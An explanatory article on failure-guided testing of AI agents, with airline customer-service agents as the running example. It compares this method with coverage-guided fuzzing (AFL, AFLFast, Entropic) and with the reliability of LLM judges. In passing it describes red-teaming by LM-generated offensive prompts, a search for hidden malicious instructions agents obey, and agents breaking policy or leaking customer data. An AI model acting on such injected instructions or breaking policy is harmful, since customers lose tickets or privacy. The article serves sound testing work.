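# Failure-Guided Test Generation for AI Agents and Its Analogy with Coverage-Guided Fuzzing

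## What failure-guided test generation is

Failure-guided test generation is a method of testing AI agents that uses the results of earlier tests to help choose the next one. A program gives the agent a task, checks whether the agent did it correctly, and after a failure writes more tests like the one the agent failed. This loop and most of the method's vocabulary come from fuzzing, which finds bugs in ordinary software by running a program repeatedly on automatically generated inputs. Agents increasingly act through tools, and some of those actions, such as a refund or a cancellation, are hard to reverse. Users can also bring an agent far more situations than people can write tests for by hand.

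### An agent and its tests

An agent is a system in which an AI model chooses actions over several steps to complete a task. For instance, an airline's booking agent chats with customers and calls tools that look up, change or cancel reservations, and it must follow a written policy. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) includes a complete policy for such an agent. Under it, the flights on a basic economy ticket cannot be changed, and all flights in a reservation must be in the same cabin class. Any customer may cancel within 24 hours of booking. After that, a customer in economy needs travel insurance and a reason that the insurance covers, unless the airline cancelled the flight. Once a customer has flown any part of the trip, the agent may not cancel the rest and must pass the case to a human. The tools do not enforce these rules on changes and cancellations, so if the agent calls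 the cancellation tool for a ticket that the policy does not allow it to cancel, the tool cancels the ticket anyway.

A test case consists of a task, a starting state, any messages the agent will receive and a way to judge the outcome. For conversational agents, *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) lists the usual parts: a description of the customer's situation, the initial contents of the database, the behaviour the policy requires and sometimes the tool calls a correct agent would make. Another AI model normally plays the customer. In an example from *AdaT²* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the customer has a reservation with two unflown business-class flights and asks whether the first can move to economy while the second stays in business. The agent passes if it answers no.

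A run is one execution of the agent on one test case. Runs of the same test can have different results because the model's output varies. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent that succeeds at a task 75% of the time passes three runs in a row about 42% of the time.

The oracle is whatever decides whether a run passed or failed. It can be an ordinary program, such as the one Yao and colleagues use to compare the database at the end of the conversation with the one correct final database. This catches an agent whose last message is "Your flight has been booked" when no reservation exists. Where no such check is available, the oracle is often another AI model, called a judge, which reads the record of the run and compares it with written criteria. Judges make mistakes, so they sometimes report a failure when the agent did nothing wrong.

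*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines a failure mode as a recurring pattern of failures that share a mechanism or cause, and stresses that it must describe how the model fails, not just the topic of the input. If an agent wrongly changes a basic economy flight for a customer who pleads, and then for one who threatens, the two failures probably belong to the same mode. The failure rate is the share of runs that fail. It is meaningful only for a stated distribution of test cases, since anyone can raise it by picking harder tests.

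### The loop

The search keeps a collection of test cases, called a corpus. Each test case is a seed that the search can use to make new ones. One turn of the loop has five steps.

1. Select a seed. Suppose the search picks the test about the two business-class flights.
2. Mutate it. A mutation is a change to a seed that produces a new test case. The customer might now claim that a colleague of the agent had already promised the change, or might raise the matter only after an unrelated request. A language model usually writes the new wording, because random edits to the characters would give an agent nonsense to read.
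3. Run the agent on the new test, starting from a fresh copy of the database.
4. Judge the run with the oracle, and save the test if the agent failed.
5. Update the corpus. The search records a feedback signal, meaning whatever it takes from the run to guide later choices, and decides whether the new test deserves a place among the seeds.

The search then repeats from the first step until the budget runs out. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) describes software fuzzers using a general loop with the same structure.

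Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, applied the loop to agents that follow written directions through simulated houses. Each seed is an instruction, such as to walk from the kitchen to the living room and then through a green door. The search picks seeds in proportion to a score based on past failures. It then makes either a small change, which tends to preserve whatever caused the failure, or a large one, which sends the agent on a different route. Across three navigation agents, this method found 23% to 34% more failing tests than the best of three rival methods, one of which was random testing. The researchers also sorted the failures by which ability failed first (perception, memory, planning or decision). Their method found the most failures in every group, though four groups are a coarse measure of variety.

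### Four ways to obtain tests

Feedback is optional in testing. The main approaches differ in how much the next test depends on what happened in the earlier ones.

With a fixed set, people prepare the tests in advance and every agent gets the same ones, such as the 50 tasks in the airline part of τ-bench. A fixed set makes it easy to compare agents and to notice when an old fault has come back. It can include very unusual situations, but only if somebody thought of them. For example, a tester who suspects that the agent mishandles partly flown trips can write a test for that.

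Random generation draws each test from some distribution and ignores all earlier results. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev et al., 2026) uses it as a baseline for testing an in-car navigation assistant. A program picks features at random, such as the type of venue, the cuisine, the minimum rating and the politeness of the speaker, and a language model writes a request that fits them. Random generation finds rare failures slowly, but the share of its tests that fail is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate under the chosen distribution, which a guided search does not provide.

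Failure-guided search uses the verdicts on earlier tests to choose the next one. In Huang and colleagues' formulation, each test x has a verdict f, which is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. After t tests, the history is the list (x₁, f₁), …, (xₜ, fₜ), and the search draws the next test from a distribution that depends on this list. Random generation is the special case in which the distribution does not depend on the list. Failure-guided search gives higher probability to tests that resemble earlier failures.

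An early experiment shows how strong this lean can become. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one language model to write questions that would draw offensive replies from a chatbot. Without guidance, 3.7% of half a million questions succeeded. The researchers then trained the question-writing model with a reward for offensive replies, and in the most aggressive setting its success rate passed 40%. By then the model was mostly repeating one successful approach, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", as in asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible.

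A method described as "adaptive" can adjust to verdicts without being designed to find failures. Lin and colleagues give a kind of mutation full reward when the agent passes the resulting test, half when the verdict is inconclusive, and none when the agent fails. They do this because they want valid tests of the policy's boundaries, and a failing verdict may only mean that the test or the judge was defective.

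Search guided by new behaviour replaces the verdict f in the history with a record of what the agent did. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) looks for hidden malicious instructions that an agent will obey. It stores a test as a seed when the test makes the agent call its tools in a sequence that no earlier test produced, even if the agent did nothing wrong. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) describes an earlier use of the same principle outside testing, called novelty search, in which a robot in a maze earns credit for ending up somewhere new, whether or not it is closer to the goal. This works better than rewarding progress in some mazes and similar problems where apparent progress leads into a dead end.

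People often confuse failure guidance with behaviour guidance, which is easy to do because both are described in terms of seeds, a corpus and mutation. Chen and colleagues use failures to guide their search, while Zhang and colleagues use unfamiliar tool sequences. Suppose a customer who has already flown out asks an airline agent to cancel the return flight, and the agent correctly transfers the case to a human for the first time in the campaign. A search guided by new behaviour would store this test and mutate it, but a search guided only by failures would ignore it. If the agent instead wrongly changes a basic economy ticket for the fiftieth time, with the usual tool calls, only the failure-guided search would favour the test.

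Sorokin and colleagues found that a search guided only by failures repeated itself more than random generation did. On the navigation assistant with GPT-5 as its model, the failure-guided search averaged 209 failing tests in two hours, against 56 for random generation. To compare variety, they pooled the failures from all methods, clustered similar ones, and drew samples of equal size from each method. Averaged over all the systems they tested, the failure-guided samples reached 72% of the clusters and the random samples reached 78%. A variant that also rewarded tests for being worded differently from earlier failures matched the 78%, but found fewer failures in total. These results don't show that the failure-guided search found fewer kinds of failure overall, because equal samples remove its advantage in numbers, and 209 repetitive failures may still cover more clusters than 56 varied ones.

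### Four failure modes and a thousand random runs

Suppose an airline's AI agent has exactly four failure modes, each run shows at most one of them, the runs are independent, and the oracle is always correct.

| Mode | What the agent does wrong | Share of random tests | Expected cases in 1,000 runs | Chance of at least one case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Changes the flights on a basic economy ticket | 1 in 10 | 100 | almost 100% |
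| B | Moves one flight of a reservation to a different cabin class | 1 in 100 | 10 | more than 99.9% |
| C | Cancels an uninsured economy ticket after 24 hours because the customer is a gold member | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| D | Cancels the rest of a partly flown trip after first handling an unrelated request | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | about 10% |

The expected number of cases is the rate multiplied by 1,000. For the last column, a mode with rate p does not appear in one run with probability 1 − p and in all 1,000 with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, so the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. For C this is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%, so there is a 37% chance of never seeing C even though its expected count is one. A tester needs about 3,000 random runs for a 95% chance of seeing C, and about 30,000 for D.

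A budget of 1,000 runs is realistic, since Sorokin and colleagues ran roughly 900 tests in each two-hour search. The rate for A is probably too high for a good agent. Lin and colleagues generated 1,176 tests in four domains, and a human expert confirmed an agent fault in only 12 of them, just one of which was among the 300 airline tests. The tests targeted the edges of the policy, so they are not a random sample of customer requests.

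Random testing of the invented agent yields about 111 failures, and 100 of them are cases of A. After its first 100 runs, a failure-guided search will typically have ten cases of A, one of B and none of C or D to learn from. Suppose it mutates those failures, the new tests mostly fail in the same way as the originals, and the share of failing runs rises to 40%, about the level that Perez and colleagues reached. The search then reports 400 failures where random testing would report about 111, but every one of the 400 could be a case of A. A tester who looked only at the total would call this a great improvement, even though random testing would almost certainly have found B and would have had a better than even chance of finding C.

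Feedback might still help, but how much depends on why a failure mode is rare. The rate of D is how often a random test creates the relevant situation multiplied by how often the agent then errs. Perhaps only 1 random test in 1,000 involves both a partly flown trip and an earlier unrelated request, and the agent then errs 1 time in 10. A search that learned to build such tests would trigger D in about 1 run in 10. But the same overall rate of 1 in 10,000 could come from a situation that occurs in half of all tests and where the agent errs 1 time in 5,000. Steering towards that situation would only double the rate, unless the search could find a more specific detail that makes the error more likely.

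Even in the favourable case, the search needs something to lead it there. A case of B might do so if one mutation happens to add a flown leg. A passing test in which the agent handled a partly flown trip correctly might also work, but only if the search keeps such tests. A total count of failures cannot show whether feedback helps the search reach C and D in fewer runs than random testing or only leads it to more cases of A.

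## How coverage-guided fuzzing tests ordinary software

Coverage-guided fuzzing looks for inputs that crash a program, such as a damaged image file that crashes an image viewer. The fuzzer changes existing inputs at random, records which parts of the program each new input runs, and keeps the inputs that reach code no earlier input reached. The best-known fuzzer of this kind is Michal Zalewski's AFL (American Fuzzy Lop). Most of what follows also applies to its successor, AFL++.

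*Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (Zalewski, 2014) describes running AFL on a program that reads JPEG images, starting from a text file containing only the word "hello". The program rejected this file because it did not start the way a JPEG does. AFL had no description of the format, but it still produced files that the program accepted as valid JPEGs (Gutmann, 2016), although they did not necessarily show a recognisable picture.

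### What the fuzzer records and keeps

Before testing starts, AFL instruments the program by adding a few instructions at each point where the code branches. The code between two branch points is a basic block, and a transition from one block to another is an edge. Edge coverage is a record of the edges the tests have taken. Each block has a random number. When the program enters a block, the added instructions combine its number with the previous block's number to get a position in a table of 65,536 counters, then add one to the counter there. Two edges can share a counter, but this is uncommon in programs of ordinary size.

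Recording edges gives a fuzzer more information than recording blocks. AFL++'s *Technical Details* compares a run that passes through blocks A, B, C, D and E with one that passes through A, B, D, C and E. Both visit the same blocks, but the second takes three edges that the first does not: B to D, D to C and C to E. This helps find security bugs, which come from unexpected transitions more often than from reaching a new block.

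AFL also records roughly how many times a run takes each edge. It sorts the counts into eight ranges: 1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31, 32–127, and 128 or more. If every earlier run took an edge once and a new run takes it twice, that counts as new behaviour, but a loop that repeats 48 times instead of 47 does not, because both counts fall in the same range.

The main loop resembles the one for agents, and AFL calls its corpus the queue. If a mutated input makes the program take a new edge, or take a known edge a number of times that falls in a new range, AFL adds that input to the queue as a seed. It discards inputs that run normally and do nothing new.

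AFL mutates inputs without regard to what they mean. It first flips bits one after another, adds and subtracts small numbers, and inserts values that often cause errors, such as 0 and the largest possible integer. Later it makes several random changes at once, inserts or deletes stretches of bytes, and splices two inputs together. Most of the mutated inputs produce no new coverage, so the method depends on keeping the few that do.

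AFL's documentation describes a small experiment that ran blind and guided versions of the fuzzer on GNU patch, a program that applies lists of edits to text files. Every version started from the same dummy text file, and the blind one ran for about as long as the guided ones.

| What made the fuzzer keep an input | Blocks reached | Edges reached |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (blind fuzzing) | 228 | 265 |
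| New blocks | 855 | 1,130 |
| New edges | 1,452 | 2,070 |
| New edges or new ranges of counts (AFL) | 1,765 | 2,597 |

The starting file alone reached 163 edges, so blind fuzzing added about 100 and AFL added more than 2,400. This experiment covered only one program and measured code reached rather than bugs found. In a second experiment on the same program, AFL's full rule produced one crash and the other versions produced none, which is too little data to compare them.

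The queue typically grows to between 1,000 and 10,000 inputs. The fuzzer keeps old seeds when it adds new ones because different seeds can lead into different parts of the program. Some earlier fuzzers kept a single input and tried to make it cover as much code as possible. According to AFL++, this worked little better than blind fuzzing.

### A crash that needs one four-byte word

A small program from *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain* (Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury, 2016) shows why it helps to keep partial progress. The program reads a four-character word and crashes only if the word is "bad!". It checks the characters in order, moving to the next only if the current one matches. Each match leads to code that the program would not otherwise run.

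Each character is one byte, which has 256 possible values, so there are 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion, possible four-character words. A fuzzer that guesses whole words at random needs about that many tries on average.

Now suppose the fuzzer keeps partial matches. It starts with "test", which has no correct letters, and each mutation replaces the character at one random position with a random value. The chance of choosing the first position is 1/4 and the chance of then choosing "b" is 1/256, so the chance of producing "best" is 1/1,024, and the fuzzer needs about 1,024 tries on average. The word "best" does not crash the program, but it is the first input to reach the second check, so the fuzzer keeps it. Changing the "e" to "a" takes another 1,024 tries on average, as does each of the next two changes, from "bast" to "badt" and from "badt" to "bad!". The average total is 4 × 1,024 = 4,096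 tries.

This is about a million times fewer than blind guessing needs. A blind guess has to get all four bytes right at once, so the expected numbers of tries for each byte multiply, whereas they only add up when the fuzzer keeps each correct byte.

The calculation assumes that the program checks the characters one at a time, in separate branches. If it compared all four in a single step, "best" would run the same code as "test" and the fuzzer would discard the new input. A fuzzer that changed only one byte at a time could then never get from "test" to "bad!". Some tools get past such checks by switching to symbolic execution, which analyses the program's code to work out the value a check requires.

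The figure of 4,096 also assumes that mutations choose the position and value uniformly at random, and that the fuzzer always mutates its most advanced seed. The last assumption is unrealistic, because a fuzzer with thousands of seeds cannot determine which is closest to a crash. It may also make far too many mutations of each one. If it made 65,536 mutations of every seed before moving on, it would take about 262,000 tries to find "bad!", 64 times as many as necessary.

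### Dividing the effort among seeds

In AFL, a seed's energy is the number of mutations the fuzzer makes when it selects that seed, and the rule that sets the energy is called a power schedule. To find a good schedule, Böhme and colleagues treat fuzzing as a Markov chain, a random process that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Each state is a path through the program, and pᵢⱼ is the probability that mutating the seed for path i produces an input that takes path j. The fuzzer needs 1/pᵢⱼ mutations on average to get from i to j, so that would be the right energy for the seed. In the four-byte program this is 1,024 at each step, but in a real program the probabilities are unknown.

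The researchers also found that AFL spent most of its effort on a few common paths. They ran it for ten minutes on nm, a tool that lists the names of functions and variables in a compiled program. About 30% of the paths it found were each exercised by only one input, while about 10% were each exercised by between 1,000 and 100,000 inputs. On many of the common paths, the program rejects the input as an invalid file.

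Their modified version, AFLFast, therefore starts each seed with little energy, raises it each time the fuzzer returns to the seed, and lowers it for common paths:

p(i) = min( (α(i)/β) × 2^s(i) / f(i), M )

Here p(i) is the energy of the seed for path i, α(i) is the energy AFL would have given it, and β is a constant greater than 1 that keeps the early attempts short. The fuzzer has already selected the seed s(i) times, and f(i) inputs have taken the same path. M is an upper limit. Suppose α(i)/β is 1,000 for two seeds and the fuzzer has selected each of them five times. If 100 inputs have taken the first seed's path, it gets 1,000 × 32/100 = 320 mutations. If 10,000 have taken the second seed's path, it gets about three.

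A simpler variant skips a seed while its path has received more inputs than average. Otherwise, it doubles the seed's energy each time the fuzzer selects it. In the four-byte program, the newest seed gets 1 mutation, then 2, then 4, up to 512, for a total of 1,023. The fuzzer therefore finds the crash after about 4,000 tries, without advance information about which seed is furthest along.

AFLFast found six vulnerabilities in nm about seven times faster than AFL on average. It also found three that AFL missed in all eight 24-hour runs. A team in the Cyber Grand Challenge, a hacking contest between automated systems, compared the two on 150 programs. AFLFast exposed errors 19 times faster on average. In one run, it found seven errors that AFL missed and missed four that AFL found. Both fuzzers use the same mutations, so Böhme and colleagues expect AFL to find the same vulnerabilities eventually.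 But when time is limited, a large enough difference in speed determines whether a fuzzer finds a rare bug at all.

It is less clear which schedule is best. Giving every seed a small, constant amount of energy produced the most crashes early in the AFLFast experiments, but after 24 hours this had fallen well behind AFLFast's own schedule. AFL++ nevertheless uses a version of the constant schedule by default, and its developers rank it as the most effective. They have modified the schedules since the original experiments, which may explain the difference.

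AFLFast assigns energy to a seed based on how common the seed's path is. *Boosting Fuzzer Efficiency* (Böhme, Manès and Cha, 2020) introduces Entropic, a schedule that instead uses the variety of behaviour that the seed's mutations produce. Entropic is built into LibFuzzer, another widely used fuzzer. Energy has a slightly different meaning in Entropic, where it sets the probability that the fuzzer selects the seed for its next mutation.

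The measure of variety is Shannon's entropy:

H(t) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

The sum is over features, where a feature is a branch paired with a range for how many times the program takes it. For a seed t, pᵢ is feature i's share of all the features that mutations of t exercise. If one seed's mutations split 3/4 and 1/4 between two features, its entropy is 0.56 (using natural logarithms). If another seed's mutations split 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 among three features, its entropy is 1.04, and the fuzzer selects the second seed nearly twice as often.

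The fuzzer has to estimate these shares from what it has seen:

pᵢ = (Yᵢ + 1) / (S + ΣYⱼ)

Yᵢ is the number of mutations of t that have exercised feature i, and S is the number of features that the whole search has found. The added 1 gives every feature an equal share at the start, so a new seed has the highest possible entropy and the fuzzer selects it early. Without the 1, a seed that the fuzzer had never mutated would have zero entropy, and the fuzzer would never select it. Entropic also counts only rare features, because nearly every input exercises the common ones, which made all seeds look alike.

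In six-hour runs on 263 programs, Entropic covered more features than LibFuzzer's original schedule on about 77% of them. On about half, it reached the same coverage at least twice as fast. The programs on which it did worse had about twice as many branches on average, probably because the overhead of keeping the extra counts grows with the number of branches. The evidence on bugs is more limited because few runs crashed, but Entropic found most crashes sooner and found three bugs that the original schedule missed. Entropic had become LibFuzzer's default by the time Fraser introduced a reprint of the paper in 2023.

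### What happens to crashing inputs

None of these schedules gives a seed more energy because it caused a crash. AFL does not normally use crashing inputs as seeds at all. Its manual describes separate folders for the queue, crashes and hangs (inputs that make the program exceed its time limit). In AFL++'s source code, an input joins the queue by default only if the program finishes normally and the run shows new coverage. If the program crashes in a way that differs from earlier crashes, the fuzzer saves the input for a person to examine but does not mutate it. LibFuzzer, as Böhme, Manès and Cha used it, stops at the first crash.

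The fuzzer uses coverage to guide its search and reports the crashes it finds. In the four-byte example, "best", "bast" and "badt" all pass, and the fuzzer finds "bad!" only because it kept them. A search that kept only failing inputs would have nothing to build on until it found the crash, so it would do no better than chance. In this respect, the tool-sequence search of Zhang and colleagues is closer to fuzzing than the failure-guided search of Chen and colleagues.

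Leaving crashing inputs out of the queue is practical because a crash ends the run. Small variations on a crashing input will often stop at the same place and never reach the code beyond it. This reason applies less strongly to agents, because an agent that wrongly cancels a ticket can continue the conversation and make further mistakes.

Some fuzzers use failures as guidance. Woo and colleagues developed one that mutates a seed more often if its earlier mutations caused crashes. Böhme and colleagues object that this leads the fuzzer to produce more crashes from errors it has already found. Failure-guided testing of agents could likewise keep finding the same errors.

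AFL also has an optional crash exploration mode. The tester supplies an input that crashes the program, and AFL mutates it and keeps only the mutated inputs that crash the program by a new path. Both failure and coverage therefore guide the search. Testers can use this mode to study a known bug, for example to find out how much control an attacker could gain through it. The equivalent for an airline agent would start from one wrongful cancellation and look for different conversations that also end in one. This would help a developer understand the fault, but the search would discard every passing test, including any that might lead to an unrelated fault.

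### The conditions on which fuzzing relies

Fuzzing makes up for its crude mutations by running a very large number of tests, so each test must be fast. In the experiments on Entropic, programs ran between 10,000 and 100,000 times a second. At the lower speed, 4,096 runs take less than half a second and 4.3 billion take about five days. At the speed of Sorokin and colleagues' tests of an in-car assistant, 4,096 runs would take about nine hours. To save time, AFL starts the program once and copies the running process for each test, which makes testing fast programs up to twice as fast. It also abandons inputs that take much longer than usual.

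Runs must also be repeatable. Fuzzing engineers call a program stable if the same input always takes the same path. SRLabs' *Fuzzing Made Easy #8* (2026) lists common causes of instability, including random numbers, timers and data left over from an earlier run. If an edge appears by chance, the fuzzer may store an input as a new discovery even though the mutation didn't cause it. According to AFL++'s *Frequently asked questions (FAQ)*, stability above 90% is usually fine, and testers should try to improve it if it falls much lower. The FAQ adds that fuzzers have still found bugs in programs with stability not far above 20%.

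Small changes to an input should mostly have small effects, so that a seed's mutations keep whatever made the seed worth keeping. In the four-byte program, three-quarters of the mutations of "best" still begin with "b", so they still reach the second check. Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury illustrate this with image files, where perhaps 10% of the mutations of a valid image are valid, compared with 0.001% of the mutations of an invalid one. Checksums break this condition, because changing a single byte makes the checksum wrong and the program rejects the whole file. Testers often disable these checks in the version they fuzz.

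Coverage-guided fuzzing depends on the assumption that new coverage marks progress towards untested behaviour. Zhang and colleagues explain that this is reasonable for ordinary programs because a branch usually separates two different things the program can do. If an input is the first to make a condition fail, the program has probably done something new. The assumption fails when the program compares a whole word in one step, because a nearly correct word then produces the same coverage as a completely wrong one. Even where the assumption holds, reaching new code does not guarantee that the fuzzer will find a bug there.

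Finally, fuzzing needs an easy and unambiguous way to detect failure. When a program crashes, the operating system reports it, so testers don't have to specify the correct output for each of millions of random inputs. Fraser describes counting only crashes as bugs as a pragmatic alternative to assuming that an oracle, a way to tell whether an output is correct, will "magically appear". However, an ordinary fuzzer misses errors when the program finishes normally with the wrong answer. Testers can catch some of these errors by adding checks that crash the program on purpose. The AFL manual suggests doing so when two libraries for arithmetic on large numbers give different results for the same calculation, or when compressing and then decompressing a file does not give back the original. Neither check requires the tester to know the right answer in advance.

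## Deciding whether the agent failed a test

An airline agent that cancels the wrong ticket does not crash and usually ends the conversation with a polite confirmation, so the tester needs another way to recognise the failure. Wrong verdicts do more harm in a guided search than in a fixed set of tests, because each verdict also helps choose the next tests.

### Three kinds of oracle

A final-state check, such as the database comparison in τ-bench, examines only the state that remains after the agent finishes. It is fast and repeatable, but it cannot show where in the conversation the agent's behaviour went wrong, as *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out.

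A final-state check also misses bad behaviour that ends in the right state. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for a run in which the agent completes the task but breaks the required procedure. A judge found 131 of these, and the researchers checked them all by hand and confirmed 92% to 95%. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of faults that a final-state check could miss. A telecom agent added data to a customer's plan, and $4.00 to the bill, before telling the customer the price. If the customer had then agreed, the final database would have been correct. A retail agent refused to discuss another customer's order but revealed that customer's user ID and part of the shipping address, which changed nothing in the database.

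The opposite mistake is to fail an agent for a good solution that nobody expected. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy during a booking task. The model failed the test as written, although its solution was better for the customer than the expected one.

A check against a written specification applies explicit rules to the record of the run. For example, a program can look for a cancellation call that comes before the customer's confirmation. *PROBE* (2026) uses such programs to check that the conversation contains the information a tool call needs, and that the call has the right format. *Beyond Task Completion* takes the list of actions the agent performed and removes those the task required. Any that remain were unnecessary or forbidden. These checks work only if someone can write the rules in a form a program can apply. That is easy for the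 rule against cancelling a partly flown trip, since the program can look up the flights. Writing a program to decide whether the insurance covers a customer's reason for cancelling is much harder.

A judge can apply rules like that one because it reads the conversation much as a person would. Judges vary greatly in how well they do this. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), a judge with written grading notes for each part of the task agreed closely with people, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84 to 0.92, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. However, the researchers counted ambiguous cases as agreement. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a judge's verdicts matched people's on 99.3% of individual criteria but on only 91.7% of whole runs. If disagreements were independent, about twelve criteria per run would produce this gap.

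Judges may do better if they can investigate before they decide. *LOGICHUNTER* (Long, Zhao and Wang, 2026) built an oracle that looks up documentation, reads source code and runs small programs to check suspected bugs. About 91% of the bugs it reported were real, compared with 29% for the best oracle that used only the information it received at the start. The tests covered the software frameworks developers use to build agents, where source code and documentation can often show whether a suspected bug is real. A judge of a customer-service conversation may have nothing comparable to consult.

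### When the test is at fault

An oracle can apply its criteria correctly and still fail an agent that did nothing wrong, because the test itself is invalid. The test may refer to a reservation that doesn't exist, or require something that contradicts the policy. The AI model that plays the customer can also depart from its script. In the data leakage experiments, one simulated customer claimed that required personal details were already "in the system" and invented a travelling companion. Another confirmed made-up reservation details after the agent said it could not verify the booking, and the rest of the conversation was based on false information. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) addresses this by asking for separate verdicts on the agent and the simulated user.

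The fault may also lie in the surrounding software or in the task itself. The UK's AI Security Institute warns that bugs sometimes prevent an agent from solving a task it could otherwise solve, which is one reason it reads transcripts as well as counting passes. Anthropic found tasks in a popular coding benchmark that asked for a script without saying where to save it, although the grading program looked for it at one particular path. It recommends writing a reference solution for every task to prove that the task is possible. If a strong model fails all of a hundred attempts, Anthropic considers the task more likely to be at fault than the model.

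A defective test that no agent can pass is especially harmful in a failure-guided search. It fails on every run, and many of its mutations inherit the defect and fail too. A search that selects seeds by how often they fail will therefore favour it over a test that exposes a real but occasional error.

### What repeated runs add

Running each test once doesn't show whether the agent failed by chance or because it misunderstands a rule. Suppose a search runs 1,000 valid tests once each, and the agent has a 2% chance of failing each one. About 20 tests fail, but they are no harder than the other 980. If the tester runs those 20 again, the expected number of failures is 0.4. If 20 tests had instead failed because the agent misunderstands a rule and gets it wrong 80% of the time, about 16 of them would fail again.

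Running a test ten more times separates rare failures from frequent ones quite well. A test with a 2% failure rate has an 18% chance of failing at least once in ten new runs, but less than a 2% chance of failing twice or more. A test with an 80% failure rate fails eight times on average. The tester should leave the original failure out of the count, because the test was selected for having failed.

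Repeating only the failed tests takes fewer runs than repeating every test, but it misses tests that the agent passed by luck. If the agent fails a test one time in five, a single run will usually pass, and the search may discard the test. Repeated failures also don't show that the agent is at fault, since the test may be invalid or the judge may misread every run in the same way. Even a 2% failure rate can matter if the failure is serious, such as cancelling someone's flight.

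*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a model's score drops when it has to be right consistently. Its benchmark has 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to get a whole family right across repeated tries. All five scored 100% when one success in several attempts was enough, so they were able to answer the questions but did not do so reliably.

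Some of this drop comes from multiplying probabilities. If errors were independent, a model that was right 97% of the time would answer four questions in a row correctly 89% of the time, and sixteen in a row 61% of the time. The exact percentages don't carry over to agents, because these were single questions without tools, 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, and the researchers built the families from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. But an airline agent may have to make a dozen correct decisions in one conversation, so a small error rate per decision matters more for it than for a model answering one question.

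### How many fail verdicts are right

Suppose the agent fails in 1% of runs, and the judge flags 90% of these failures but also 2% of good runs. In 10,000 runs, the judge correctly flags 90 of the 100 failures and wrongly flags 198 of the 9,900 good runs. Only 90 of its 288 fail verdicts, or 31%, are right.

The share of fail verdicts that are right is the judge's precision:

precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × a)

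Here p is the agent's true failure rate, r is the share of failures that the judge catches (its recall), and a is the share of good runs that it flags (its false-alarm rate). With the same judge, precision falls as the agent gets better:

| True failure rate | Failures in 10,000 runs | Failures caught | Good runs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 900 | 180 | 83% |
| 1% | 100 | 90 | 198 | 31% |
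| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | about 200 | 4% |

To reach 90% precision when 1% of runs fail, the judge could wrongly flag only about one good run in a thousand. A judge can agree with people on most runs and still have low precision. The judge in the example is right on 98% of runs, but a judge that passed every run would be right on 99% without catching any failures.

In a real case from *PROBE*, the judge wrongly flagged most of the good instances. Two of the paper's authors labelled 207 instances in which a policy might have been broken, and found 42 violations. The judge caught 38 of them, a recall of 90%, but it also flagged 121 of the 165 instances without a violation, so its precision was 24%. Violations were common in this sample, so the low precision came from the high rate of false positives. A judge with the same recall that flagged only 2% of the good instances would have had a precision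 of about 92%. The two labellers agreed almost perfectly, so the policies were clear enough to apply.

A tester who knows the judge's error rates can still estimate how often the agent fails. *Catching One in Five* recommends the 1978 Rogan–Gladen estimator, which subtracts the false-alarm rate from the observed rate of fail verdicts and divides the result by the recall minus the false-alarm rate. In the example, this gives (2.88% − 2%) / (90% − 2%) = 1%, the true failure rate. However, the estimator cannot identify which 90 of the 288 fail verdicts are right. A failure-guided search needs that information to choose its seeds.

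### What a search does with the judge's mistakes

If the search rewards fail verdicts, it collects the conversations that produce them most reliably. The cause can be a fault in the agent or a feature of the conversation that causes the judge to make a mistake. For example, the judge might tend to mistake a refusal for consent when the agent first repeats the customer's request. Mutations that keep the customer's long, emotional request will then keep prompting the agent to repeat it, leading to more false fail verdicts.

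If the search makes ten mutations of each of the 288 tests that received fail verdicts above, 900 mutations come from tests the agent really failed and 1,980 from good runs that the judge misread. Real failures are often intermittent. If the agent fails on 20% of the 900, the judge catches 162 of those 180 failures and raises about 14 false alarms on the other 720 mutations. If the misreading has a stable cause and the judge repeats it on 80% of the 1,980, it adds 1,584 false alarms. Under these assumptions, precision falls from 31% to 9% after one round.

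If the judge's mistakes were random, it would flag only 2% of the 1,980 mutations, or about 40, and precision would rise to 75%. Using verdicts to guide test generation can therefore filter out random errors, but it amplifies systematic errors that survive mutation more often than the agent's real faults do.

The tester cannot rule this out by measuring the judge's accuracy beforehand on ordinary runs. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a judge's error rates can depend on the runs it reads, so rates measured on one agent may not hold for another. The same reasoning applies when a search changes which runs the judge sees. The paper's remedy is to check a random sample of the runs being judged, drawn with known selection probabilities. The paper does not test this with live AI judges. In a guided search, the tester would check some of the search's fail verdicts by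 hand while the search is running.

### AgentEval and the conversation as evidence

Like an outside tester, AgentEval, built by Lin, Zhang and colleagues, can only chat with the agent, and its judge sees only the conversation. It first holds 12 to 16 exploratory conversations and turns them into a graph. Each node is a kind of agent reply, such as asking the customer to confirm a cancellation, and each link records what the customer did between one reply and the next. A language model then writes tests that disturb the conversation at each node, for instance by having the customer confirm before the agent has asked.

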